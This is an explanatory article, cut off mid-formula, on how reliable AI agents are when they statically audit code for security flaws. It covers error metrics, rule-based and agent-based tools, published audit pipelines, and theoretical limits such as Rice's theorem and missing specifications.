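# AI audits of AI-written code, and how reliable static audits by AI agents are

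## What an AI code audit is and how its errors are counted

In an AI code audit, an AI model examines a program's source code and reports any flaws it finds, or reports that it found none. Suppose a small company wants a web service that stores its customers' orders. An AI agent (a language model that works through a task in steps and can open files, search them and run commands) writes the service, and nobody at the company reads all of the code. The company then gives the same files to a second agent and asks whether the service is safe to ship. The second agent reports six problems, each with a file and a line number, and judges the rest of the code sound. Someone at the company now has to decide how much to trust that report.

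How confident an AI audit sounds is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits recounts how Anthropic's model Claude described a nonexistent bug in detail and without hedging. The mistake came to light only when a person ran the tests. A better guide is how often such answers have been right in the past and in which direction they err. Measuring this requires a few definitions.

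The author model is the model that wrote the service, and the auditor model is the model that examines it. They may be the same model. A finding is one claim by the auditor model that a particular piece of code has a particular flaw, so the page in the example contains six findings. A clean report is an audit result that names no flaws.

### Reading code and running it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a *static code analyzer*, which analyses code without executing it, from a *dynamic code analyzer*, which runs the program on a real or virtual processor and observes how it behaves. A static audit, accordingly, examines code by reading and searching it, without running it. To test the order service dynamically, someone would start it, send it a malformed order and watch what happened. This shows what the service does, but only for the inputs that the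 tester thought to send. A static auditor can consider paths through the program that no test has exercised, but has to infer what the code would do on them.

Some commercial products combine static auditing with running code. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, each finding from its audit agent, Codex Security, includes a description, the file and location, how critical the flaw is, its root cause and a suggested repair. A static audit can produce all of these. For some findings, the system also runs commands or tests in an isolated container and attaches the output as evidence, which goes beyond a static audit.

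Static analysis is much older than language models. Conventional static analysers apply rules that people have written. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven tools for finding security flaws, including CodeQL and Semgrep, the two conventional analysers that come up most often in this field. CodeQL turns a program into a database and runs queries over it, while Semgrep looks for patterns in the structure of the code.

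Many of these rules look for a connection between two points. A source is a place where untrusted data enters the program, and a sink is an operation where such data can do harm. The following lines, adapted from CodeQL's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, contain one of each:

```python
def show_orders(request, customer):
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '%s'" % customer)
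```

The source is the value `customer`, which comes from the web address that a visitor typed. The sink is the call to `cursor.execute`, which sends a query to the database. A visitor who types `ann` gets Ann's orders, but one who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early. The database then receives the condition `customer = 'x' OR '1'='1'`, which is true of every row in the table, so the visitor gets everybody's orders. Programmers call this an SQL injection, after the language of the query.

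The usual fix is to pass the value separately from the query text, so that the database library treats it as data whatever it contains. The same CodeQL page also shows a version that looks fixed but is still vulnerable. In that version, the programmer passes the value separately but puts quotation marks around its placeholder, and most libraries add their own. The safe and unsafe lines differ only by the programmer's two quotation marks, so a reader has to know how the library behaves to tell which line is safe.

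A rule-based analyser handles the example with what Semgrep's documentation calls taint analysis. The rule lists patterns for sources, sinks and sanitizers, which are operations that make data harmless. The analyser marks data from a source as tainted, follows it through assignments and function calls, and reports a finding if it reaches a sink without passing through a sanitizer. It relies heavily on the rule's author to get these lists right. If the rule lists a function called `sanitize_input` as a sanitizer, the analyser treats its output as clean without checking whether the function cleans anything. It also misses tainted data that reaches a sink no rule lists. CodeQL's *About data flow analysis* describes further gaps, such as library functions whose source code is unavailable and calls whose target isn't known until the program runs.

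An auditor model needs no such list. It can open `sanitize_input` and assess it (the next section describes how). It can also look for flaws that involve no tainted data. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026; SAST stands for static application security testing), in which the vendor explains its own design, argues that the hardest vulnerabilities are usually of this kind: the code appears to enforce a check, but the check does not guarantee what the system relies on. For example, the order service might confirm that a visitor has logged in but not that the order on the screen belongs to that visitor. An injection rule would have nothing to match, because no hostile text reaches the database. To call this a flaw, the auditor needs a specification, a statement outside the code of what the code is supposed to do. Here, the specification is that customers may see only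 their own orders.

### Review, audit and triage

People use the term "AI code audit" for three jobs, which differ in what the auditor model receives. An agent that is good at one is not necessarily good at the others.

An AI auditor reviewing a single change receives a diff, which shows the lines that a programmer or an author model has just added and removed. The cheat sheet *Secure Code Review*, written for human reviewers, recommends diff-based reviews for daily work and baseline reviews, which cover the entire codebase, for occasions such as a new application, a major release or the aftermath of an incident. The company with the order service is asking for a baseline review, or whole-codebase audit.

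A diff is short, but the flaw may be in code that it doesn't show. For example, an old function may paste its argument into a database query and be harmless for years because only fixed values reach it. The flaw becomes exploitable when a new page passes the function something a visitor typed, yet every line added in the diff looks ordinary. A whole-codebase audit includes the old function, but it may also include a great deal of other code. The live projects and modules that Li and colleagues scanned range from about 1,700 lines of code to about six million. The auditor model has to choose where to look, and it can miss a flaw because it never opens the file that contains it.

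Triage means checking whether each warning produced by another tool is right. IRIS, one of the systems in the same study, works partly this way. CodeQL traces suspicious paths through a program, and a language model then re-examines them. OpenAI says that it deliberately did not build Codex Security around an imported list. Triage can discard false warnings, but it cannot add a flaw that the earlier tool missed. In a test by Li and colleagues on 35 known flaws in which a C or C++ program follows a pointer that points to nothing, CodeQL produced 1,110 warnings, which covered 12 of the flaws. Even a perfect triage of those warnings would miss the other 23.

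### True and false findings

*SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023), a NIST evaluation of static analysis tools, uses "site" to mean a place in a program where an operation happens. Each site is either flawed or sound, and the auditor either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. A true positive is a real flaw that the audit reports. A false positive is a reported flaw that doesn't exist. A false negative is a real flaw that the audit misses, and a true negative is a sound site that it doesn't flag.

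Three ratios follow, with TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives:

- Recall is the share of the real flaws that the audit reports: TP / (TP + FN).
- Precision is the share of the findings that are real flaws: TP / (TP + FP).
- The false discovery rate is the share of the findings that are false: FP / (TP + FP), or one minus precision.

Whether a finding counts as real depends on the standard used. Delaitre and colleagues distinguish a weakness, a defect that may or may not lead to trouble, from a vulnerability, which someone could trigger or exploit to break the system's security policy. A finding can correctly identify a weakness that isn't a vulnerability, so two people who count the same six findings by different standards can calculate different precision.

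Suppose the order service has 1,000 places to check, and 10 of them have real flaws. The auditor model has a recall of 80% and raises a false alarm on 2% of the sound places.

| | Real flaw | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | about 20 | about 28 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 970 | about 972 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The audit finds 8 of the 10 flaws. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 990 sound places, or about 20. Only 8 of its roughly 28 findings are real, so its precision is about 29% and its false discovery rate is about 71%. Most of the findings are wrong, even though the auditor rarely flags a sound place, because there are 99 sound places for every flawed one.

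In general, if a share p of the places has flaws, the recall is r and the false alarm rate on sound places is f, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

The share p affects precision as much as any property of the auditor does. If half of the 1,000 places in a test set have flaws, the same auditor will report 400 real flaws and 10 false ones, a precision of almost 98%. Delaitre and colleagues caution that flawed places are much rarer in practice than in artificial test sets, where each flawed example is often paired with a repaired version. On such a set, a tool that flagged everything would reach a precision of 50%. They therefore also compute a discrimination rate, in which a tool gets credit for a flaw only if it flags the flawed version and not the repaired one, so a tool that flags everything scores zero.

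False positives take time to check. Li and colleagues spent more than 150 person-hours examining 355 warnings and the causes of the false ones, or at least 25 minutes per warning. At that pace, one person would need about twelve hours to check the 28 findings and would spend eight of those hours on false positives. To raise precision to one half without losing recall, the auditor would have to flag only about 0.8% of the sound places instead of 2%.

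The places that the auditor did not flag look much better at first sight. Only 2 in 972 have a flaw. But 99% of the places were sound before anyone read a line, and the person who has to decide about shipping cares less about the average place than about whether anything is left. If the auditor catches each flaw with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, the chance that it catches all ten is about 11%. (Real flaws are unlikely to be independent in this way: an auditor that does not know how a library behaves will tend to miss every flaw that turns on it.)

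Researchers often combine recall and precision into one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. The auditor in the example scores about 0.42. So would an auditor with a recall of 29% and a precision of 80%, which would miss seven of the ten flaws and raise hardly any false alarms. Delaitre and colleagues prefer to keep the two measures separate. This helps teams choose an auditor, since a team worried mainly about break-ins would want high recall, while a team short of reviewers would want high precision.

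### What can be measured on real code

The table can include missed flaws only because the example specifies how many there are. Nobody at the company knows that number. Someone can calculate the audit's precision by checking how many of the six findings are real. Calculating recall also requires the total number of real flaws, which can't be learned by checking the findings.

Recall can therefore be measured only on code whose flaws are already known, which Delaitre and colleagues call ground truth. Each source of such code has a drawback. Published flaws are realistic, but a single program seldom has enough of them for statistics. Small artificial programs can supply any number of flaws but are much simpler than production software. Testers can also plant flaws in real programs, but when the NIST group did so, the tools found the planted flaws at different rates from the existing ones,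 so recall on planted flaws may not carry over to naturally occurring ones.

Li and colleagues report recall and precision on 265 known flaws. On 24 live projects and modules, they report the number of warnings and a false discovery rate estimated from a sample, but no recall. That rate needs some care because OpenAI's coding agent Codex, one of the tools being compared, judged which of the sampled warnings were real, and people checked part of its work. On the known flaws, the researchers counted a warning in a vulnerable file as false whenever it did not match a flaw on their list, though they granted that some of these warnings might point to real flaws that nobody had recorded. Precision on such a benchmark can therefore come out too low.

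The number of findings is the easiest figure to obtain, but it measures neither precision nor recall, because it counts true and false positives together and leaves out the misses. On the 35 pointer flaws mentioned above, CodeQL gave 1,110 warnings and found 12 of the flaws, Anthropic's agent Claude Code gave 93 and found 16, and Codex gave 60 and found 22. Ranking the three by number of findings would reverse their ranking by flaws found. The number also depends on how a tool groups its results. When tainted data can reach a sink by several routes, Semgrep reports only one, and once a programmer has closed that route, the next scan reports another. A count of zero doesn't mean that code has no flaws, since Semgrep reported nothing on the code with the 35 pointer flaws.

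## How an AI agent reads a codebase for flaws

An agent that audits the order service starts with a folder of files and an instruction. It can list the files, search them for text with a command such as `grep` or `rg`, and open a file or a range of lines. The output of each command enters the model's context window, which is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. The model then chooses what to search or read next, and it makes many such choices during an audit.

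### From entry points to a finding

The agent usually begins by mapping the program's components and its entry points, where outside data comes in. In the order service, the entry points might be the login page, the page that lists a customer's orders, a URL for cancelling an order and a nightly job that imports a supplier's price list.

The agent then works out what each component is for, because the same line can be a flaw in one program and the purpose of another. GitHub, whose Security Lab publishes the prompts of its auditing agents, gives the example of a command-line tool that exists to run its user's scripts. An attacker who injects a command into such a tool gains nothing, since the tool would have run the command anyway. If nobody has written a specification, the agent has to use the purpose it infers from the code and documentation instead, and some programs provide little evidence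 of their purpose. GitHub had the most trouble with desktop applications, because it is often unclear whether they should trust other programs on the same computer.

Next, the agent lists places to examine more closely. It can search for operations that are often dangerous, such as `cursor.execute`, or compare pieces of code that should look alike. Peter Stöckli, one of the researchers behind these agents, says in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* that language models are especially good at finding inconsistencies, and that access control flaws are often inconsistencies in which one address lacks a check that similar addresses have. The agents found such a flaw in Outline, a program for writing documents in teams. Adding a person to a document required permission to manage its users, but adding a whole group required only permission to edit. An editor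 could therefore add a group he belonged to and give it administrator rights.

A suspicious line seldom settles the matter, so the agent follows the code in both directions. It searches for the callers of the function, to learn where the data comes from, and it opens the functions that the code calls, to learn what they do. A flaw that GitHub found in the chat program Rocket.Chat shows why the second direction matters. In simplified form, the login code was:

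```typescript
const valid = validatePassword(password, storedHash);
if (!valid) return false;
```

These lines look correct, but `validatePassword`, which is in another file, returns a promise instead of true or false. A promise is JavaScript's placeholder for a result that is not ready yet, and JavaScript treats every promise as true. As a result, in one of Rocket.Chat's possible setups, anyone could log in to an account that had a password by typing any password. The fix is to add `await`, which makes the program wait for the result.

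The agent also has to look for a guard, which is code that makes the suspicious place safe. If the order service passes the customer's name through `sanitize_input` before building the query, the agent opens that function. Injection is still possible if the function only strips spaces, because quotation marks get through, but not if it rejects everything except letters.

Sometimes an agent cannot see the code that would make a suspicious line safe. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) gives a worked example on five files from deliberately vulnerable projects. Two scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, propose possible flaws, and agents then check the code behind each one. One program pasted an ID into a query, but only after checking that the ID contained only digits. The agents dismissed this candidate because digits alone cannot change the structure of a query. Another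 program pasted a coupon code into a query after calling a validation routine, but the routine's rules were in a file the agents had not received. The agents marked this candidate as needing review and named the missing rules, rather than guessing from the routine's name that it worked. Ordinary Python code in the workflow keeps such a candidate off the confirmed list even if a later agent disagrees.

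If no guard turns up, the agent writes the finding. GitHub's prompts demand a file, a line number, a realistic attack and an account of what the attacker would gain. A separate session then tries to refute the finding by reading the code again and looking for a guard or an obstacle that the first one overlooked. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), in which the internet infrastructure company describes its own auditing system, warns that an agent left to check its own findings will confidently confirm them all. (How reliable the separate check is comes up in the section on confirming findings.)

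### Three ways to divide the work

General coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code do all of these steps themselves. They receive the repository, a prompt and their usual tools, then decide what to search for and which files to open. This freedom is useful for finding flaws that no existing rule describes, like the missing ownership check in the order service, but it also means the agents may leave parts of the code unread.

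Hybrid systems use a conventional analyser for part of the work. CodeQL's built-in lists of sources and sinks omit many project-specific functions. IRIS, described by Li and colleagues, fills this gap with a language model, which labels the functions defined or imported by the project that could be sources or sinks. IRIS puts these labels into prepared CodeQL queries, CodeQL finds paths from sources to sinks, and the model reviews each path to discard false ones.

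Going through every function seems important. LLMDFA, another system in the comparison, also asks a model for sources and sinks, but guides it with a few examples. The model's answers tended to resemble the examples, and Li and colleagues traced nearly all of LLMDFA's misses to labels that did not match the project's real functions. IRIS is limited by needing a query template for each type of flaw. In the comparison it had templates for four types, none of which covers a customer looking at someone else's order.

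KNighter uses the model earlier, to turn a past fix into a rule that would have caught the original flaw. The rule is a small program for the Clang Static Analyzer, a conventional analyser for C and C++. KNighter uses the model to rewrite the rule until it compiles, then refines it to reduce false alarms. The analyser can then apply the rule to millions of lines without the model reading them. But the rule may be as narrow as the fix it came from. Li and colleagues found 13 flaws that KNighter missed even though its rules included the right functions, because the flawed code used those functions in a way the rules did not describe.

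RepoAudit follows paths through the code from predefined source points. At each one, a model reads the function there and decides which callers or callees to read next. When a path reaches a predefined sink, RepoAudit reports a possible flaw and has the model check the path again. The model analyzes only one path at a time, but RepoAudit covers only paths that begin at the predefined source points. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, had to identify source functions by hand before they could run RepoAudit, and they note that it covers only three kinds of memory error.

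| System | Who picks the starting points | Who follows the path | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Claude Code | The agent, by searching | The agent, by reading | The agent |
| IRIS | The model, by labelling functions | CodeQL | The model |
| KNighter | A rule that the model wrote from a past repair | Clang Static Analyzer | The same rule |
| RepoAudit | A predefined list | The model, one function after another | The model |

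The division of work can matter more than the choice of model. Codex and RepoAudit both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in part of the comparison, and Codex found far more of the known flaws. A gap remained even when RepoAudit had a full list of the relevant functions, and Li and colleagues attribute much of it to RepoAudit's rigid prompt. The prompt requires the model to describe each path in a set format, but the descriptions were often incomplete or impossible for the next program to parse. Letting a conventional analyser do the tracing, as IRIS does, has an advantage in large files. The flaws that Codex and Claude Code missed tended to be in longer files than the ones they found, while file length made little difference to IRIS.

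### A leak that the search never reached

Codex, Claude Code, KNighter and RepoAudit all missed the same flaw in the Linux kernel. The kernel exchanges messages with ordinary programs through a system called netlink, and its function `nlmsg_new` sets aside memory for a new message. Code that calls it must later release the memory. Here is the pattern in simplified form, with invented names for everything except the allocating function:

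```c
msg = nlmsg_new(size, flags);
if (!msg)
    return;
if (fill_in(msg) < 0)
    return;          /* leaves msg in memory */
send_and_release(msg);
```

If `fill_in` fails, the function returns early without releasing the message. Each time this happens, the kernel loses a little memory. Programmers call this a memory leak. Anyone who knows what `nlmsg_new` does can see the problem within seconds.

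Li and colleagues examined the session records to find out why the agents missed the flaw. Codex and Claude Code had both inspected the file and used `grep` and `rg` to look for functions that allocate memory. Neither identified `nlmsg_new` as one, probably because the file is complex and has more than 17,000 lines. A text search for `malloc` or `alloc` would also not match the function's name. The other two systems were unlikely to do better, because KNighter's rules recognised only a few release functions, such as the kernel's standard `kfree`, and RepoAudit's default list contained only common allocation and release functions.

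The agents never judged whether the early return was safe, because a model cannot reason about a flaw that its search has not brought up. A reader of the report cannot tell whether an agent checked a piece of code and cleared it or never considered it, because the list of findings omits both.

Agents also misjudge code they have examined. In the image-processing program ImageMagick, Claude Code found memory that the program allocates but fails to release when a function returns early. It called the path safe because the memory is released some 46 lines further down, but the function returns before reaching that point. Such errors were a minority of the misses in the C and C++ part of the benchmark. Li and colleagues attribute 40 of Codex's 44 misses and 40 of Claude Code's 45 to functions whose role the agent had not recognised or to places it had not looked.

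Codex and Claude Code found more memory leaks when they were given a complete list of each project's allocation and release functions, with nothing else changed. Codex found 45 of the 50 leaks instead of 34, and Claude Code found 48 instead of 40. This suggests that they had missed some leaks because they lacked knowledge of the project. A company may not have a complete list, but a programmer who knows the code could write down its unusual functions before an audit. That is probably a better use of an hour than writing a longer prompt about being thorough.

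### A pipeline that begins with threat modelling

GitHub's taskflows are meant to control what an agent looks at while preserving its freedom. A taskflow is a file that lists tasks for a language model, each with its own prompt. A program runs the tasks in order and stores the results in a database, where later tasks can look them up. GitHub's Security Lab prefers this to one big prompt because context windows are limited and models tend to leave out steps of a long assignment. Separate tasks are also easier to debug.

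The first group of tasks is threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a program, through which entry points, and what they could gain. One task divides the repository into components. Others list each component's entry points, with the web address and request method where there is one, and record what an ordinary user is allowed to do. Later tasks use this record to judge attacks: an attack that gives the attacker no more power than an ordinary user already has is not a vulnerability. In one program, the agent noticed that a user who could only read a document could make an editable copy of it. It dismissed the issue because the same user could have copied and pasted the text.

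A second stage suggests the types of flaw that each component is likely to have. GitHub gives the model a fairly open prompt here but forbids it to start auditing, which it sometimes did without that rule. A third stage checks each suggestion in a fresh context, with a prompt that describes the suggestions as unverified speculation and finding nothing as an acceptable result. GitHub modelled this split on its earlier work with CodeQL, in which agents successfully triaged warnings using strict criteria. The third stage triages the suggestions as if they were warnings from an unreliable scanner.

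One objection is that the model is checking its own work. GitHub says the fresh context and different prompt make the check a real second look, and the third stage did reject most of the suggestions. But without a comparison against a single-stage audit, we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from splitting the audit into stages. A second run on the same code can also produce entirely different findings, so GitHub recommends several runs, possibly with different models.

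Stöckli told Help Net Security that older models needed more instructions for the same task, but that too many can restrict what today's models come up with. His team tests prompts against each other and drops any instruction that brings no visible benefit. This is a practitioner's observation without published figures, but it gives teams a reason to retest old prompts when they change models.

### Many narrow tasks instead of one long session

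Cloudflare came to a similar division of labour after trying a simpler approach. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company pointed a general coding agent at a repository and asked for vulnerabilities. The agent produced findings but covered very little. Cloudflare estimates that one session on a repository of 100,000 lines usefully examines perhaps 0.1% of what an attacker could try before the context window fills up. The agent then has to summarise earlier material, which can erase findings it had already made.

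A coding agent also pursues one idea at a time, while an audit consists of thousands of small, unrelated questions. Cloudflare adds that a crash in the middle of a session loses hours of work, and that an agent confined to one repository cannot see how other programs use its code. A single run of Cloudflare's first audit procedure found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together, and in the company's experience these tended to be the simpler ones.

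The tenth of a percent is a rough guess, but the finding that repeated runs keep finding new bugs does not depend on it and matches what GitHub saw. Single agents also did well in the comparison by Li and colleagues, although that benchmark covered only eight types of flaw.

Cloudflare's first procedure was about 450 lines of prompts that ran in one session. Three reconnaissance agents worked in parallel to write a description of the program's architecture. One "hunter" agent for each class of attack then tried to break the code. Validators tried to disprove each finding. A program then checked the format of the surviving findings, and a fresh agent compared them with the source code again.

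The company later turned these phases into a harness, a program that starts many separate agent sessions, gives each a narrow task and stores the results in a database. Reconnaissance still comes first, and its agents can now create attack classes specific to the repository, in addition to about ten built-in ones. About fifty hunters typically run at once, each with one attack class and a hint about where to look. The harness is meant to keep every session below a quarter of its context window. A hunter that finds something outside its task can start another agent to pursue it.

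Before filing a finding, the hunter must specify who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses. This eliminates empty claims, such as that someone with permission to write to the database can write to it. Ordinary code then checks that the cited files exist. Finally, a validator, which cannot file findings of its own, tries to disprove the finding.

The harness also divides each repository into cells, one for every combination of program area and attack class, and creates new tasks for cells that still seem poorly covered. When a flaw is in a shared library, tracer agents check whether an attacker's data can reach it through each program that uses the library.

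Cloudflare's harness also marks every hunt without findings as shallow and runs it again. A hunt that ends unusually fast has more often hit a broken dependency than sound code, and the harness can record an error message from the model's provider as a successfully completed task. A company that asks a single agent about its order service has no such protection, so a clean report may come from an agent that barely read the code.

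Cloudflare's hunters compile and run pieces of the code as well as reading it, so its results don't reflect static audits alone. The company says that giving the hunters a safe place to do this brought the biggest improvement in quality. Cloudflare also connected Semgrep, a conventional analysis tool, to the harness, but the hunters never called it in a month of runs.

### Looking for a developer's mistaken assumptions

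A hunter can be told to look for command injection, but not for a kind of flaw that has no name. Liu and Böhme propose a method for finding those flaws. Their system, CREED, reads one function at a time and infers what the developer must have assumed while writing it. Following a single prompt, the model lists the function's actions, from individual operations up to the purpose of the whole, and infers the assumptions behind each action, which the paper calls beliefs. It then judges whether each assumption is reasonable by ordinary security standards and works out the conditions under which it would fail. The table shows this analysis for two real functions.

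| Step | A function that signs users in | A function that cancels payments |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Gives the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password | Checks the payment's site and status, then cancels it |
| Assumption | An attacker cannot tell the two cases apart | Belonging to the same site is enough to cancel the payment |
| Reasonable? | Yes, this is standard practice | No, the payment may be somebody else's |
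| When it fails | The function does the slow work of hashing the password only for known users, so the response times differ | A user cancels another user's payment on the same site |

The developer tried to keep the sign-in function from revealing which users exist, but its response time still reveals this. None of the other tools in the test found this flaw.

Every tool in the test ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test used 50 flawed functions from 45 projects, and all the flaws were disclosed after the model's training data ended. CREED identified and explained 39 of the 50 flaws. The best alternative, which let the model reason at length under a general prompt to find vulnerabilities, identified 34. CREED also produced fewer findings, 310 compared with 384. When Liu and Böhme removed the step that lists the function's actions, CREED found 30 flaws, so the order of the questions seems to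 matter.

CREED's lead of five functions out of 50 is modest, and it depends on how many findings are counted per function. The general prompt led by 27 flaws to 23 when only the first finding for each function counted, but CREED led by 34 to 29 when the first two counted.

More importantly, most of the tools received the flawed function directly, so the test doesn't measure how well they find the right function among thousands, the step that failed with `nlmsg_new`. Running CREED on every function would avoid the search, but it produced about six findings per function in this test. At that rate, a program with 1,000 functions would yield about 6,000 findings, most of which someone would have to dismiss.

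Reading functions in isolation also hides guards that are in other functions. Liu and Böhme checked the first finding for each of the 50 functions by hand and judged 37 to be real, including 14 flaws they had not been looking for. Ten of the 13 false findings described a danger that a caller or a called function had already removed. CREED also missed some flaws because they broke rules that no function contains. In one program, a user without permission to download a file should not be able to share it either. CREED missed the violation because this rule is specific to that application and does not follow from general security practice.

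## What an audit by reading can establish in theory

Better searches and more precise questions would help agents find more flaws, but some limits would remain even for an agent that read every line of the order service.

### No method is right about every program

In 1951, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no automatic method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. This result, Rice's theorem, is about what programs do when they run. Questions about their text, such as whether it contains the word `execute`, are easy to settle.

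To see why, suppose an analyser could always tell whether a program would ever delete the customers' orders. Take any program A that has nothing to do with orders, and write a new program that runs A and then deletes the orders. The new program deletes the orders if and only if A finishes, so the analyser could be used to tell whether A finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program, so the analyser can't exist.

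It follows that any analyser looking for such behaviour will, on some programs, miss a flaw, raise a false alarm or give no answer. Its designer has some choice among these failures. An analyser that reports everything it can't prove safe will miss no flaws but will raise false alarms, while one that reports only what it can prove dangerous will raise no false alarms but will miss flaws.

Under the theorem, a person or a tool can still prove that a particular program is free of a particular kind of flaw. The theorem gives no failure rate for analysers, and it does not imply that the order service is one of the hard cases. Agents usually fail for more ordinary reasons long before they reach the theoretical limit, as with the `nlmsg_new` leak.

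A more practical difficulty is that a clean report is a much stronger claim than a finding. An auditor needs only one triggering input to show that a flaw exists, but to show that there is none, it has to rule out a flaw for every input and every path through the code. Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Code-Augur* that an agent may reason well about one or a few paths, but a judgment that code is secure has to hold for all of them.

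### Soundness and completeness

Two terms describe what an analyser can guarantee. Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, define soundness as the ability to detect all possible errors of a certain class. A complete analyser, in the matching sense, reports only real errors. (The terms can be confusing. Smaragdakis (2016) notes that researchers who study running programs typically call a tool sound if it warns only of true bugs.)

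Soundness guarantees a recall of 100% for that class of errors, and completeness guarantees no false positives. Either is easy to achieve alone, since an analyser that flags every line is sound and one that never flags anything is complete. By Rice's theorem, no analyser that always gives an answer can be both sound and complete for every program.

Conventional tools are often unsound too. *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), a manifesto about static analysis, describes unsoundness as ubiquitous in practical tools that analyse whole programs. Smaragdakis attributes the gaps to highly dynamic language features, such as code that a program generates while running. The manifesto calls a tool "soundy" if it handles most of a language soundly and leaves out a few features that experts know about. Users of such a tool can at least find out what it ignores.

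An AI auditor has no comparable list of exceptions, and the flaws it misses can change from one run to the next. It isn't complete either, since it can report a bug that doesn't exist, as Claude did in the Trail of Bits case. No proof guarantees its recall, which has to be measured empirically, but it may still find more flaws than a sound analyser that covers only one class of error.

### The missing specification

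Even a perfect reading of the code would leave open what the code was meant to do. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *The Specification as Quality Gate* that AI review is circular when nobody supplies a specification. The argument runs as follows:

1. Code is right or wrong only in relation to what it is supposed to do.
2. The code shows what the program does, and the same code can be right for one purpose and wrong for another.
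3. An auditor that sees only the code can find places where its parts contradict each other, but has to guess the intent behind the rest.
4. An auditor model that learned from much the same text as the author model will tend to make the same guesses.

The review then "checks code against itself, not against intent", as Zietsman puts it.

Trail of Bits gives an example that fits the second step. A C function returns `n + 1`, and C doesn't define what happens if `n` is already the largest number its type can hold. The developer may know that `n` never gets that large, in which case the function is fine. Or the developer may have seen that one compiler wraps round to another value, and other code may depend on this. The line is the same in both cases. Three leading models translated the function into Python, where integers have no fixed maximum, and none caught the difference.

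The first step is weaker than it looks, because some code, such as code that leaks memory or allows SQL injection, is wrong for almost any purpose. In Zietsman's own first experiment, five Python functions were planted with textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error in splitting a list into pages. Claude found all five in each of five runs without a specification.

The results changed when the code broke a professional convention. One function interpolated linearly between known interest rates, although the convention in bond markets is to interpolate on a logarithmic scale. In all five runs, Claude missed this, raised a concern about whether the data was sorted, and declared the implementation correct.

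In another experiment, four AI reviewers from three model families checked five functions. One function broke a medical coding rule that the external cause of an injury cannot be the principal diagnosis. None of the 20 reviews identified the error. Another function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude defended the swapped values as the official ones in all five runs, while Google's Gemini caught the mistake every time. A different model can therefore help only if it has learned the rule, and none is likely to have learned a company's unpublished policies.

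These experiments are very small, and Zietsman calls them directional. The bugs were planted, and two of the four reviewers run on Anthropic models. The experiments illustrate the argument but don't show how many real flaws depend on unstated rules.

### How much intent the code reveals

However, auditors rarely see bare code. They can infer some of the developers' intent from names, comments, tests and similar functions elsewhere in the program. In the Outline flaw described in the previous section, for example, the check for adding one person showed what the check for adding a group should have been.

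Zietsman's experiments support this reply, partly by accident. In the first version of the second experiment, comments in the functions stated the conventions, and Claude just compared the code with the comments. Zietsman had to remove this hint. Even an unused import of a Python tool for time differences seems to have helped. Amazon's assistant Q found a mistake about when the gas industry's day begins in all five runs with the import, but in only two of five without it.

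Luo and colleagues go further and have a model write down the rules it infers. In gpsd, a program that reads data from GPS receivers, their system inferred that the number of visible satellites must never exceed 184, the size of the array that stores them. The rule pointed to real flaws in more than ten drivers, which copied this number straight from incoming data, so a malicious message could push the program past the end of the array. The developers later had to enlarge the array because one type of receiver legitimately reports up to 230 satellites. The model had correctly inferred that the number of satellites must not exceed the array's size, but the size in the code was too small.

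This matters more when an AI wrote the code. If the author model also wrote the names, comments and tests, they record what it believed the company wanted. Suppose it misunderstood the request and concluded that any shop assistant may see every customer's orders. It might then write a comment and a passing test that match this mistake, and the auditor would find the code, comment and test consistent. The company's original instructions are better evidence of intent because the author model didn't write them.

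### A guard with an exception

An auditor can also guess the intent correctly and wrongly conclude that the code enforces it. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with Little CMS, a library that converts colours between formats. Each conversion involves a pixel format, which declares how many channels a pixel has, and a colour space, which implies a number of channels. The two numbers must agree, or the library will read the wrong bytes. In simplified form, the guard is:

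```c
bool IsProperColorSpace(format, space) {
    if (format.model == PT_ANY)
        return true;
    return format.model == space.model;
}
```

The guard accepts `PT_ANY`, a wildcard, without any comparison. An attacker can therefore supply a colour profile that leads to a pixel format with 13 channels and a colour space with one. At first the library only stores the two numbers. Much later, in another file, a loop runs 13 times over a four-byte buffer and reads past its end. The agent in the example judges the code secure because a matching colour model normally means a matching number of channels, and because a later check produces the error "Channel count doesn't match". That check actually compares the colour space with something else.

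In *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, Livshits overstates the story by retelling it as a bug that agents can't see. The benchmark that Luo and colleagues used contains two Little CMS flaws, and Claude Code, which could also run code, reproduced one of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but neither with DeepSeek V4 Pro. No tool reproduced the other flaw. The paper doesn't identify which of the two is its example.

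The example is more useful for showing which judgments go untested. An agent that can run code normally does so to confirm a suspicion. When it wrongly decides that a function is safe, it has no suspicion to test, so the mistake stays in the audit. Luo and colleagues respond by making the model write the assumption behind its judgment into the program as a check, in this case that the two channel counts are equal. A fuzzer then generates large numbers of inputs to try to violate the check. This goes beyond a static audit, but Livshits points out that a model that has misunderstood a component will still write its misunderstanding into the check.

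### When two reviewers miss the same flaw

A second reviewer seems an easy remedy. If each of two reviewers misses 40% of the flaws and their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. But reviewers who learned from similar material, or who find the same things difficult, will often miss the same flaws. Let p be the share of flaws that each reviewer misses and ρ the correlation between their misses. Then

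share missed by both = p² + ρp(1 − p).

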